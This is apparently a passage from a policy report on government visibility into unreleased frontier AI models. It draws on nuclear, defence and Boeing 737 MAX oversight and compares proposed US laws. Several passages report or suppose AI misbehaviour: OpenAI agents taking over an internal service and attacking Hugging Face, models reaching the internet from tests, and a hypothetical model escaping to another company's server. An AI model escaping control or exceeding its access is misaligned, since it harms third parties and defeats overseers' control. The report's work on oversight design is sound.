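The restrictions on Fable and Mythos came mainly from existing export powers and officials' willingness to stretch them. Fable was already public, so the government did not need special access to learn about the jailbreak. CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Neither the order nor the framework supplied the legal authority. If Congress had banned all government testing of unreleased models in May, Commerce could still have sent the same letter.

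Visibility played a larger part in the GPT-5.6 delay. OpenAI showed officials the model's capabilities, and they asked it to limit the launch. Without that preview, they would have had less reason and less time to ask. But the framework was not due for another five weeks, so its rules cannot explain why OpenAI complied. It more likely complied because the government had publicly used another of its powers, export controls, against a rival.

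If officials had known nothing about GPT-5.6 before its launch, they might still have found a problem afterward and suspended the model, as they did with Fable. OpenAI's customers waited about 12 days for a new model, while Anthropic's customers lost a service they may have depended on. Early knowledge can therefore make interventions less disruptive, but it may also make them more common, because asking a company to postpone a launch is easier than taking a product away from millions of people.

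The models were one of the things that changed between 2024 and 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials had much more reason to fear a release than during the first 20 months of federal testing. The models' strong hacking abilities, the government's broad export powers and the administration's willingness to use those powers were together enough to produce a restriction. Seeing a model before its release was not enough by itself, and in the Fable case it was not necessary.

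### Legal limits that could keep them apart

The law already places some limits on requiring government approval. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without an existing or new statute. Courts require clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 they stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If courts decided that a model's code or output was protected speech, which is unsettled, a permit scheme would also need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A confidential reporting duty raises fewer of these problems because it does not stop anyone from publishing a model.

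These limits work slowly. Just Security expects courts to obstruct an unauthorised permit scheme immediately, yet the export controls lasted 18 days and ended a week after Legion Legaltech sued. By the time a judge rules, a company can have lost most of its model's time at the frontier. It may also prefer negotiating to suing, because it will need the same officials' approval again.

Congress could strengthen the separation by turning section 3(c) into a law that companies can enforce. The law could forbid officials from using information from a visibility programme to delay a release except through a separate emergency process. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress's proposed temporary restrictions would fit such a process. Under a rule that ended restrictions after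 14 days unless a judge extended them, the government would have had to defend its controls on Fable in court.

An emergency process would not cover informal requests like the one to OpenAI, because nobody may want to sue over a request the company has accepted. Congress could require officials to put each request in writing, give their reasons and send a copy to a congressional committee within a few days. Secret details could stay classified. Officials could still ask a company to wait, but legislators could see whether such requests had become routine.

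Whether visibility turns into approval also depends on how agencies are arranged. California's emergency office receives reports about internal use but has no power over a model's release. The federal Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the bureau that sent Anthropic the export letter. Congress could restrict what CAISI's testers pass to the bureau while still letting them warn of imminent danger. This would reassure companies about sharing their models, but it would not have prevented the 12 June letter, which apparently followed a tip from another company.

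## What nuclear power, defence contracting and aircraft certification show

In nuclear power and civil aviation, licensing came before close inspection. Congress required private reactors to have licences in 1954, 20 years before the first inspectors were stationed at reactor sites, and the United States has certified aircraft since the 1920s. In defence contracting, officials can enter a factory because the government is buying what it makes. These sectors therefore don't show whether government visibility leads to a requirement for government approval. They do show what officials can learn before a product is in use, and what they can miss even with far more access than any government has to AI companies.

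### Nuclear power

A company needs one licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and another to run it, although a newer procedure combines the two. In its application, the company describes the plant, the accidents the plant must withstand and how its safety systems would respond. Under a combined licence, the NRC must also find that the finished plant meets the licence's criteria before the company loads fuel. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, the agency also approves plant-specific changes.

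Nuclear plant inspectors used to travel from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, a report by congressional auditors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that a trial of resident inspectors began in June 1974 and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the idea in 1977. By 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors.

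Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, according to the NRC. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks and watch staff at work. They report to the NRC, which can fine the operator or suspend its licence, and they may not socialise with plant employees. Inspectors also work at reactors under construction, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. In February 2019 the agency named two for the unfinished Vogtle 3 and 4 units in Georgia, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Resident Inspectors Chosen for New Vogtle Units* (2019). The first of those units began producing electricity in 2023.

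Companies must also report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. Under federal rules, they generally have 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect and two days to notify the NRC once a responsible officer learns of a real one. Suppliers of important parts have the same duty. A similar rule for AI could cover contractors that test models, such as Irregular.

These arrangements have failed in two ways. The first is a failure to act on early warnings. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the same valve failure and operator error had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had warned colleagues in writing,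 and the NRC had looked into the Ohio incident, but nobody sent other operators a clear warning. OpenAI's staff likewise saw their agents misbehave weeks before the Hugging Face attack and did not understand what it meant.

The second failure also happened at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years, but they could seldom examine the lid while the reactor was running because it sits inside the containment building. The NRC had also accepted the operator's case for postponing a shutdown to inspect it. In 2006 the operator admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and paid $28 million.

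### Defence contracting

The Pentagon's access to factories comes mostly from its contracts. A standard clause lets the government inspect and test goods at all reasonable places and times, including during manufacture, and reject those that do not meet the specification. The Defense Contract Management Agency keeps staff in the plants of large contractors for this purpose. Auditors can examine the records behind a contractor's costs, and many contracts require test reports.

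A company that needs classified information must first obtain a facility clearance. Officials check its ownership for foreign influence and vet its senior managers. The company must also report security breaches, suspicious contacts and changes in its ownership. The clearance is a form of pre-approval, but it controls access to government secrets, and the company can sell other products without it.

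Defence contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovery. The Pentagon's purchasing rules define an incident as a compromise of a system or its information, or an actual or potentially adverse effect on either, so contractors must report even if no one has been hurt. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days and give investigators access to them if asked. Under the rules, a report is not by itself evidence of inadequate security. This gives contractors one less reason to stay silent, but it doesn't excuse those whose security was inadequate.

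The New York and Illinois AI laws set the same reporting deadline as the Pentagon's rule, but they define an incident much more narrowly and give the government no comparable right to the underlying evidence. A rule modelled on the Pentagon's would have covered the July incident in which OpenAI agents took over an internal service, and would have required the company to keep the records.

Reporting to the government did not ensure that contractors had good security. In June 2018 the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of data, including plans for an anti-ship missile, from a Navy contractor that had kept it on an unclassified network. A year later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the security controls required by their contracts. Most had been vouching for their own compliance. In November 2025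 the Pentagon began phasing in a certification scheme that requires outside assessors for some of this work.

A purchasing clause also covers only what the government buys. An agency that bought access to ChatGPT on ordinary terms would gain no right to examine a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Defence rules have gone further, requiring large contractors that charge part of their own research to government contracts to describe each project in a Pentagon database at least once a year. An AI company that wanted public money or computing power could accept a similar condition. But companies can refuse contract terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, and a company with enough private customers can do without the contract.

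### Aircraft certification and delegated checks

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer and the agency first settle which safety rules apply. The manufacturer then uses drawings, calculations, laboratory tests and flights, some with FAA pilots, to show that the design meets those rules. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the manufacturer can apply for an amended certificate, and the review focuses on what has changed.

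The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its checking. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this, while the FAA office overseeing it had 47 staff. Delegation gives the agency expertise it could not afford to hire, but the people exercising its authority depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion.

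### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used the reading from only one.

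The fullest account of the 737 MAX's approval is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, drawing on some 600,000 pages of records. It severely criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but most of the documents it quotes are Boeing's.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, its customers or their pilots, and Boeing maintained that no rule had required it to share the documents.

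In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They noted in the meeting's minutes that presenting it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

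In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the more powerful version failed.

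Gates reports that FAA test pilots knew of the change in the summer of 2016, and that Boeing mentioned it in briefings while playing down its importance. But the engineers responsible for assessing the system did not fully understand it until after the first crash. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes were significant, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one.

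In 2015 one of the delegated employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 another concern arose about what pilots would do if the system activated repeatedly. Neither concern reached the FAA. At least four delegates knew of the ten-second simulator result and, as far as the committee could find, did not report it either. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

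### The crashes and the 2020 reform

The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off for much the same reason, killing 157.

During the 132 days between the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had both information and the power to act. Good Morning America reported that an agency analysis projected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if the MCAS software wasn't changed, or about one every three years. The FAA sent pilots a notice reminding them how to stop the tail from moving on its own, but the notice did not mention MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. FAA engineers began asking detailed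 questions about the software in January 2019, and their report was still with managers when the second aircraft crashed. China, the European Union and Canada then grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, which shows the value of having more than one government able to act.

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA group that sets pilots' training requirements. Boeing received no credit for voluntary disclosure, because it had not come forward in time. It agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement, including a $243.6 million fine. In 2024 prosecutors said the company had broken the terms. WTTW's *Justice Department Reaches Deal to Allow Boeing to Avoid Prosecution* (2025) describes a further agreement that let the company avoid a trial.

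Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. Companies that knowingly withhold this information face penalties. The act also authorized the FAA to approve individual delegates, assigned agency advisers to them and strengthened whistleblower protections.

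Congress kept the delegation system itself. HeraldNet's *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures* (2020) reports that the committee's chairman had made clear before the vote that he would not scrap it. The FAA would have needed thousands more engineers to replace it.

The FAA has been slow to carry out the reforms. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open in June 2026. One of the two is to update the FAA's rule on changed products to deal with new technology, the weakness MCAS exposed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA's administrator told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off and had concentrated on auditing paperwork. He sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories.

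A company can also sway outside tests of its product. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. A government that tests an AI model on the developer's premises, with the developer's engineers advising, would face the same risk.

### How well the comparison holds

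**Stable designs.** Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it five years and two months later (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). A leading AI model usually holds first place for seven weeks, so the lead would change nearly 40 times in that period. A certificate for one version of an internal model could be out of date within days.

That is a strong reason not to copy the type certificate, but a weaker reason to ignore the 737 MAX, because its fatal fault came from a change that Boeing treated as minor when it updated an old design. AI companies also mostly judge for themselves which changes matter. An agency could set some of the triggers for review itself, such as a new permission to use the internet or a large increase in training compute.

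Engineers can often calculate how likely an aircraft part is to fail because the physics is known. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. A system that depends on it alone would fail 10,000 times as often as the limit allows, while two independent sensors would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors instead of relying on one.

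AI developers have no comparable figures. A model's rate of misbehaviour varies with its instructions and tools, as AISI found when it changed GPT-6 Astra's instructions. A second copy of the model cannot serve as an independent check, because it may share the first one's faults. But Boeing's worst error was about how pilots would react, which physics does not predict. The company assumed they would respond quickly, although it had a test suggesting otherwise. An agency can require a company to disclose such a result without knowing how to calculate an acceptable risk.

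Aircraft and reactors must meet detailed published rules, and a weapon must meet its contract's specification. An AI company mostly writes its own safety framework, so an agency asked to approve a model would have to decide what counted as safe. The NRC's predecessor was licensing reactors well before it adopted general design criteria in 1971, and until then it relied heavily on its officials' judgement. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how unpredictable such judgement can be for a company. Companies can report test failures and incidents without an agreed standard, and those reports would help officials write one.

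A reactor poses no nuclear danger until its operator loads the fuel, and an aircraft cannot crash until it flies, so governments have an obvious moment to check each one. An AI model has no such moment, because it can act on other computers while its developer is still training or testing it. The closest equivalents are the first time staff put a model to work and the first time it gets internet access.

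Other sectors regulate a product's use before anyone can buy it. Stix and colleagues compared the American rules for several of them. A laboratory must submit security, biosafety and incident plans and then register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it can possess certain dangerous germs. To try out a new pesticide, a company needs an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which considers earlier toxicity tests. To test-market a new chemical, a company must persuade the EPA that doing so is safe and state the largest quantity it will make and the largest number of people it will expose.

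These are good precedents for regulating AI before release, but most of them require pre-approval. The exception is research on small quantities of a new chemical. The company must review the health risks and warn the people it exposes, but it does not have to notify the EPA. The federal government therefore learns less about this research than California learns about an AI company's internal use of its models. However, small quantities limit the harm a chemical can do, whereas a single copy of an AI model can be enough to break into a computer network.

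**Number of firms.** Only a few companies build large airliners or frontier models, so an agency can inspect each one closely with a small staff. Two resident inspectors at each of five AI developers would be ten people, or about a third of CAISI's present staff. But having so few firms also makes an agency dependent on them, because they employ most of the experts and the country needs their products. The House committee blamed the FAA's closeness to Boeing for much of the agency's failure, and described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging. The NRC's ban on socialising addresses only a small part of this problem. An AI agency would also have to protect inspectors whose findings displeased its own leaders.

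### What transfers to visibility

| Practice | Does it work without a power to block release? |
|---|---|
| Defect reports from companies and suppliers | Yes |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, with evidence preserved | Yes |
| Disclosure of bad test results and design changes | Yes, if hiding them carries a serious penalty |
| Resident inspectors | Yes, but they need a right of entry in law or contract |
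| Company employees certifying on the agency's behalf | No, since there would be nothing to certify |
| Construction permits, type certificates and fixed pass marks | No, these are pre-approval |

Delegation could improve government visibility if a law gave named employees at an AI company a personal duty to report dangerous findings to the government, with legal protection if they do. Boeing's delegates had government authority, but in several of these cases no rule required them to pass on what they knew. The duty would have to be explicit, and the company could not have sole control over who held the job.

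Supporters of pre-approval can reasonably reply to the table that the NRC's inspectors get answers partly because the agency can shut a plant, and that Boeing dealt with the FAA because it could not sell the aircraft otherwise. An agency limited to visibility would need another way to make companies cooperate. The threat of prosecution helps, since lying to a regulator can be a crime even if the regulator does not issue licences. But Boeing was not charged until more than two years after the first crash.

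The size of the penalty therefore matters more under a visibility law than under a licensing law. Boeing could have lost up to nearly $400 million on a single customer's orders if the FAA had learned enough about MCAS to require simulator training. A company with that much at stake could treat SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation as a minor expense.

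## Proposals for giving governments sight of unreleased models

Several proposals in Washington would let the US government see more of what AI companies build and use internally. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Most would also let the government stop a dangerous model, but a company would not need permission for each release. In that respect they are milder than the American AI Security Act, which generally requires a company to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

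The table compares them with the voluntary arrangement under which outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

| Design | Trigger | What the company discloses | To whom | How often | Internal use | Protection for secrets | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, August blueprint | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year spent on training | How much research AI does and how much of it people check | Federal regulator | Quarterly; within four business days of a material change | Covered | Confidential filings, exempt from public records requests | Emergency order; lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
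| FRONTIER Act, July | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also depend on revenue and spending | Risk summaries, incidents, verifiers' reports | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | Quarterly; 72 hours for incidents; at least every six months for verifiers | Covered | Need-to-know access; redacted public versions | Commerce order for 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Not reported | Adds AI self-improvement and more incidents | Not reported | Not reported | Probably covered | Not reported | Not reported |
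| Cantwell's principles | Frontier models under federal standards | Risks, safeguards and incidents | The public; recipient of incident reports not reported | Continuous testing; prompt incident reports | Probably covered | Not reported | Undecided |
| Senate draft, September | The most advanced models | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Government could block a release; the company could sue |
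| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Safety plans, model reports, incidents, evaluators' warnings | The public; Commerce Department | Regular reviews; 72 hours for imminent risks | Probably covered | Not reported | Only a federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Embedded evaluators | The company's consent | Internal models and records, within agreed limits | The evaluators | Continuing access | Covered if agreed | OpenAI can withhold material | None |

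### Reporting how much research AI does

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has the most detailed plan for tracking the automation of AI research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 26 October that ARI's new framework would give the US government a closer look at how AI is used to develop new models. The details here come from ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which the October framework may have changed.

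The blueprint adapts two reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, one every quarter and one soon after a major event. An AI company would report each quarter what share of its computing went to autonomous work in several categories of research. It could add its own estimates, such as researcher hours saved, but only to supplement figures an auditor can check. It would also report what share of the AI's output a person examined, and whether people could step in before that output became part of later research. If the amount of automation changed materially between quarterly reports, the company would have four business days to tell the regulator.

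These figures would fill a gap that Toner and colleagues found in California's law, which does not require companies to disclose how far they have automated their research. They would not directly measure how much faster the research was going, because human review might still slow it down. Much also depends on the definition of a material change, which the blueprint leaves to later rules.

ARI hopes the filings will help show whether automated research accelerates or stalls. Participants in the CSET workshop doubted that data could settle this in advance, but the filings would at least let the government see the evidence as it accumulated.

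### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, resembles the state laws but defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. A company would have 72 hours to report an incident once it knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred.

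Under this definition, OpenAI would arguably have had to report its agents' takeover of an internal service before they attacked Hugging Face. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have replied that it could still shut the agents down.

California's law covers "any assessment" of internal use that a company happens to make, but the FRONTIER Act would require "a summary of an assessment" every three months, which seems to oblige the company to make one. The bill would also let a company delay its public report on a model shared in a confidential preview under security restrictions, but only if it sent the report to Commerce by the time the preview began.

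A company with little revenue would be exempt from most of these requirements. The quarterly summaries apply only to companies that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would have to send the government only incident reports while it kept its models internal. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. ARI's plan has no revenue test. Anthropic's June framework, on which its draft bill is based, would cover a company that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so high spending alone would be enough.

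Trahan has been rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would also widen incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

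### Government examiners or private auditors

The proposals differ most over who should check what a company reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge continuously whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for internal use. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would send its reports to Commerce and the company at the same time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies would fall into this top tier.

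Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports this arrangement because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law, where they could soon become outdated. But the bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the verifier would have to make that judgment. There is no agreed way to compare, say, faster drug research with a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

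Verifiers would have mixed incentives. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a fix. This would give it a reason to report problems. But the company would choose the verifier, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, not by carelessness.

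ARI would start with government examiners and let private firms help only where Commerce, or another designated authority, found enough qualified firms. In the final phase, two private firms would examine each risk area, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Developers would pay fees through a fund run by the regulator, and no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Only the government could decide whether a company's safety framework was adequate. ARI accepts that limited protection from lawsuits might help start a market for verifiers, but it would reduce that protection once the public depended on their work.

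The government does not yet have enough staff for these examinations. ARI lists five areas of risk, so examining five companies in every area would mean 25 examinations. CAISI has about 30 people, little more than one per examination, and they already have other work. Private verifiers would not be available immediately either. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable licence was issued. Even if Commerce issued that licence on the day it finished the rules, the deadline could fall 18 months after the bill became law.

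Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would use both government and private testers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set the standards, testing would be continuous and independent auditors would check compliance. An aide suggested that officials with national security expertise might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private groups might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. That division matches each group's expertise, but AISI, a government tester, and Irregular, a private one, have both accidentally let a model reach the internet.

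Senators also disagree about who should run the tests. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call.

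### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, listed in the first section as resident evaluators. These evaluators could watch a model change during training, which an agency reading quarterly reports cannot do.

OpenAI has since signed its agreement with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. The agreement limits what Apollo can study. Anthropic also plans to give its evaluators broad access. METR's November study of Anthropic shows what such access can reveal, though it addressed one main question and Anthropic redacted the published version.

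These are private agreements, so a government learns what the evaluators find only if the evaluators or the company share it. The companies could also end the evaluators' access. Anthropic's draft bill would make outside review a legal requirement. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to warn the department of certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

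### A model used for three months and then shelved

Suppose a company large enough that every duty in the FRONTIER Act applies to it finishes training a model in January. Only its staff use the model, from 1 February to 30 April, mostly to build the next one, and then the company shelves it. On 1 March, the company finds that the share of its research computing that runs without human direction has risen from 10% to 30% in a month. Nothing goes visibly wrong. Each proposal is fully in force, and quarterly reports are due on the last day of March, June, September and December.

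| Design | Would the government learn of the model? | When | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI blueprint | Probably | From February if examiners see it; the jump in automation by early March | Federal regulator |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Probably | 31 March | Commerce and participating state attorneys general; perhaps the verifier earlier |
| Trahan's revision | Probably, with more about its role in research | Not reported | Not reported |
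| Cantwell's principles | If testing starts before release | During testing | Government and private testers |
| Senate draft | Perhaps not | No reported duty would reveal it | Perhaps only the company |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Perhaps not | At the evaluators' next review | Evaluators; Commerce only if they report it |
| Embedded evaluators | Only if someone passes it on | From February, if the agreement covers it | The evaluators |

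Only ARI's design has a reported deadline tied to the change in research. The company's notice might describe the change without naming the model that caused it, but an examiner could then ask which model it was. If the model had not changed the research materially, the regulator might have had to wait for the March report or an examination.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would receive the March summary two months after staff began using the model and one month before they stopped. If staff had started on 1 April instead, the next summary would have arrived on the last day of June, as the three months ended. The summary covers the risk from all of a company's internal models, so it might include little about this one. The verifier could have seen the model in February, but if it reported only every six months, there would be a 50% chance that no scheduled report fell within a given three-month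 period. The verifier would still have to report within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

Anthropic's draft could leave the government uninformed even if the evaluators knew everything. According to Baker Botts, the draft requires a report to Commerce when there is a finding of an incident or an imminent risk, and this example involves neither. The draft also requires public reports on new models, but it is unclear whether a shelved model would need one. The Senate draft's reported power concerns releases, so it might never apply to this model.

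The result changes if the model escapes from a test into another company's server on 12 February and staff recognise the escape on 20 February. The FRONTIER Act would arguably require a report by 23 February. ARI would require a prompt report. Cantwell's principles would too, since they list loss of control over autonomous agents among the incidents to report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft covers major safety incidents, but it is unclear whether an escape that hurt nobody would qualify.

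### Which objections the designs answer

Anthropic's draft and the embedded evaluators leave most sensitive information with the company, which adds little risk of theft from a government archive but also gives the government little information. ARI would collect figures about research, not training methods, but a hostile state would still value a file showing how fast every leading American company was automating. The FRONTIER Act lets companies require auditors to read documents on site and bar them from taking copies. It also lets state attorneys general receive the internal-use summaries. If Commerce and 20 state offices each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 19%. But the extra recipients make it harder for a president to hide a report, and stolen summaries would do less harm than stolen weights.

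**Cost.** All the designs focus on advanced models, and the heavier duties in the ARI, Anthropic and FRONTIER Act proposals spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act would still require the largest developers to have both a yearly compliance audit and a licensed verifier. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry resisted the auditing and data-sharing rules in the sponsors' earlier draft. Continuous testing under Cantwell's principles could cost more, depending on how often a company had to prepare a model for testers.

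**Relocation and competitiveness.** A company could not escape a federal duty by moving from California to Texas. The July FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision and ARI's blueprint would leave stricter state laws in force, so they only partly answer the complaint about differing state rules. None of the designs would bind Chinese developers that stay out of the American market. Reporting would reduce American companies' lead only slightly, but an order to stop internal use could halt their research.

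**Discouraging tests.** ARI's main figures do not depend on safety test results, so a company could not avoid reporting them by skipping a test. A company would never be penalised for truthful disclosure alone, although the disclosure could lead to an examination. The FRONTIER Act's verifier could criticise missing tests, and Anthropic's draft would require companies to test for serious risks. Embedded evaluators could notice that a company had stopped testing for a danger, but they could not make it resume.

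**Approval.** Of the proposals, Anthropic's draft deals most directly with the fear that oversight will gradually become a requirement for government approval. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model was likely to cause a catastrophe soon, as defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the state laws. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule, since the export controls that took its models offline in June did not require a judge's consent.

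ARI would let senior officials issue an emergency order before going to court, but they would have to go to court within 72 hours. Its blueprint also says that if a safeguard's adequacy is disputed, the company should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. The blueprint does not specify who may raise a dispute or how long the halt may last. An examiner might therefore be able to stop a model for longer than the 72 hours officials have before they must go to court.

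The FRONTIER Act gives officials the most time. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, Commerce could issue a provisional order for 45 days and then a final one for 90. The total of 135 days is nearly three times the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays in first place. Commerce could renew the final order after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

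The bill would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented June's export controls, because Commerce could have cited other national security grounds. The Senate draft does not resolve the objection about approval, because senators had not settled how much power the government would have to block a release. Cantwell's principles do not resolve it either, because her staff have not decided how to enforce them.

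### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, Crowell & Moring report. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, but Trahan could reintroduce her version when Democrats control the House.

Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could become its chair in January. In October she released principles that her staff expect may lead to several bills. Her position has changed since earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards. Thune and Cruz will lose their majority, so their draft with Klobuchar may need others to lead it. Anthropic has shared its draft privately with members of Congress, but Baker Botts describe it as an early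 version and name no sponsor.

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 senators. If President Trump vetoed a mandatory law, overriding him would take two-thirds of the House and at least 11 Republican senators.
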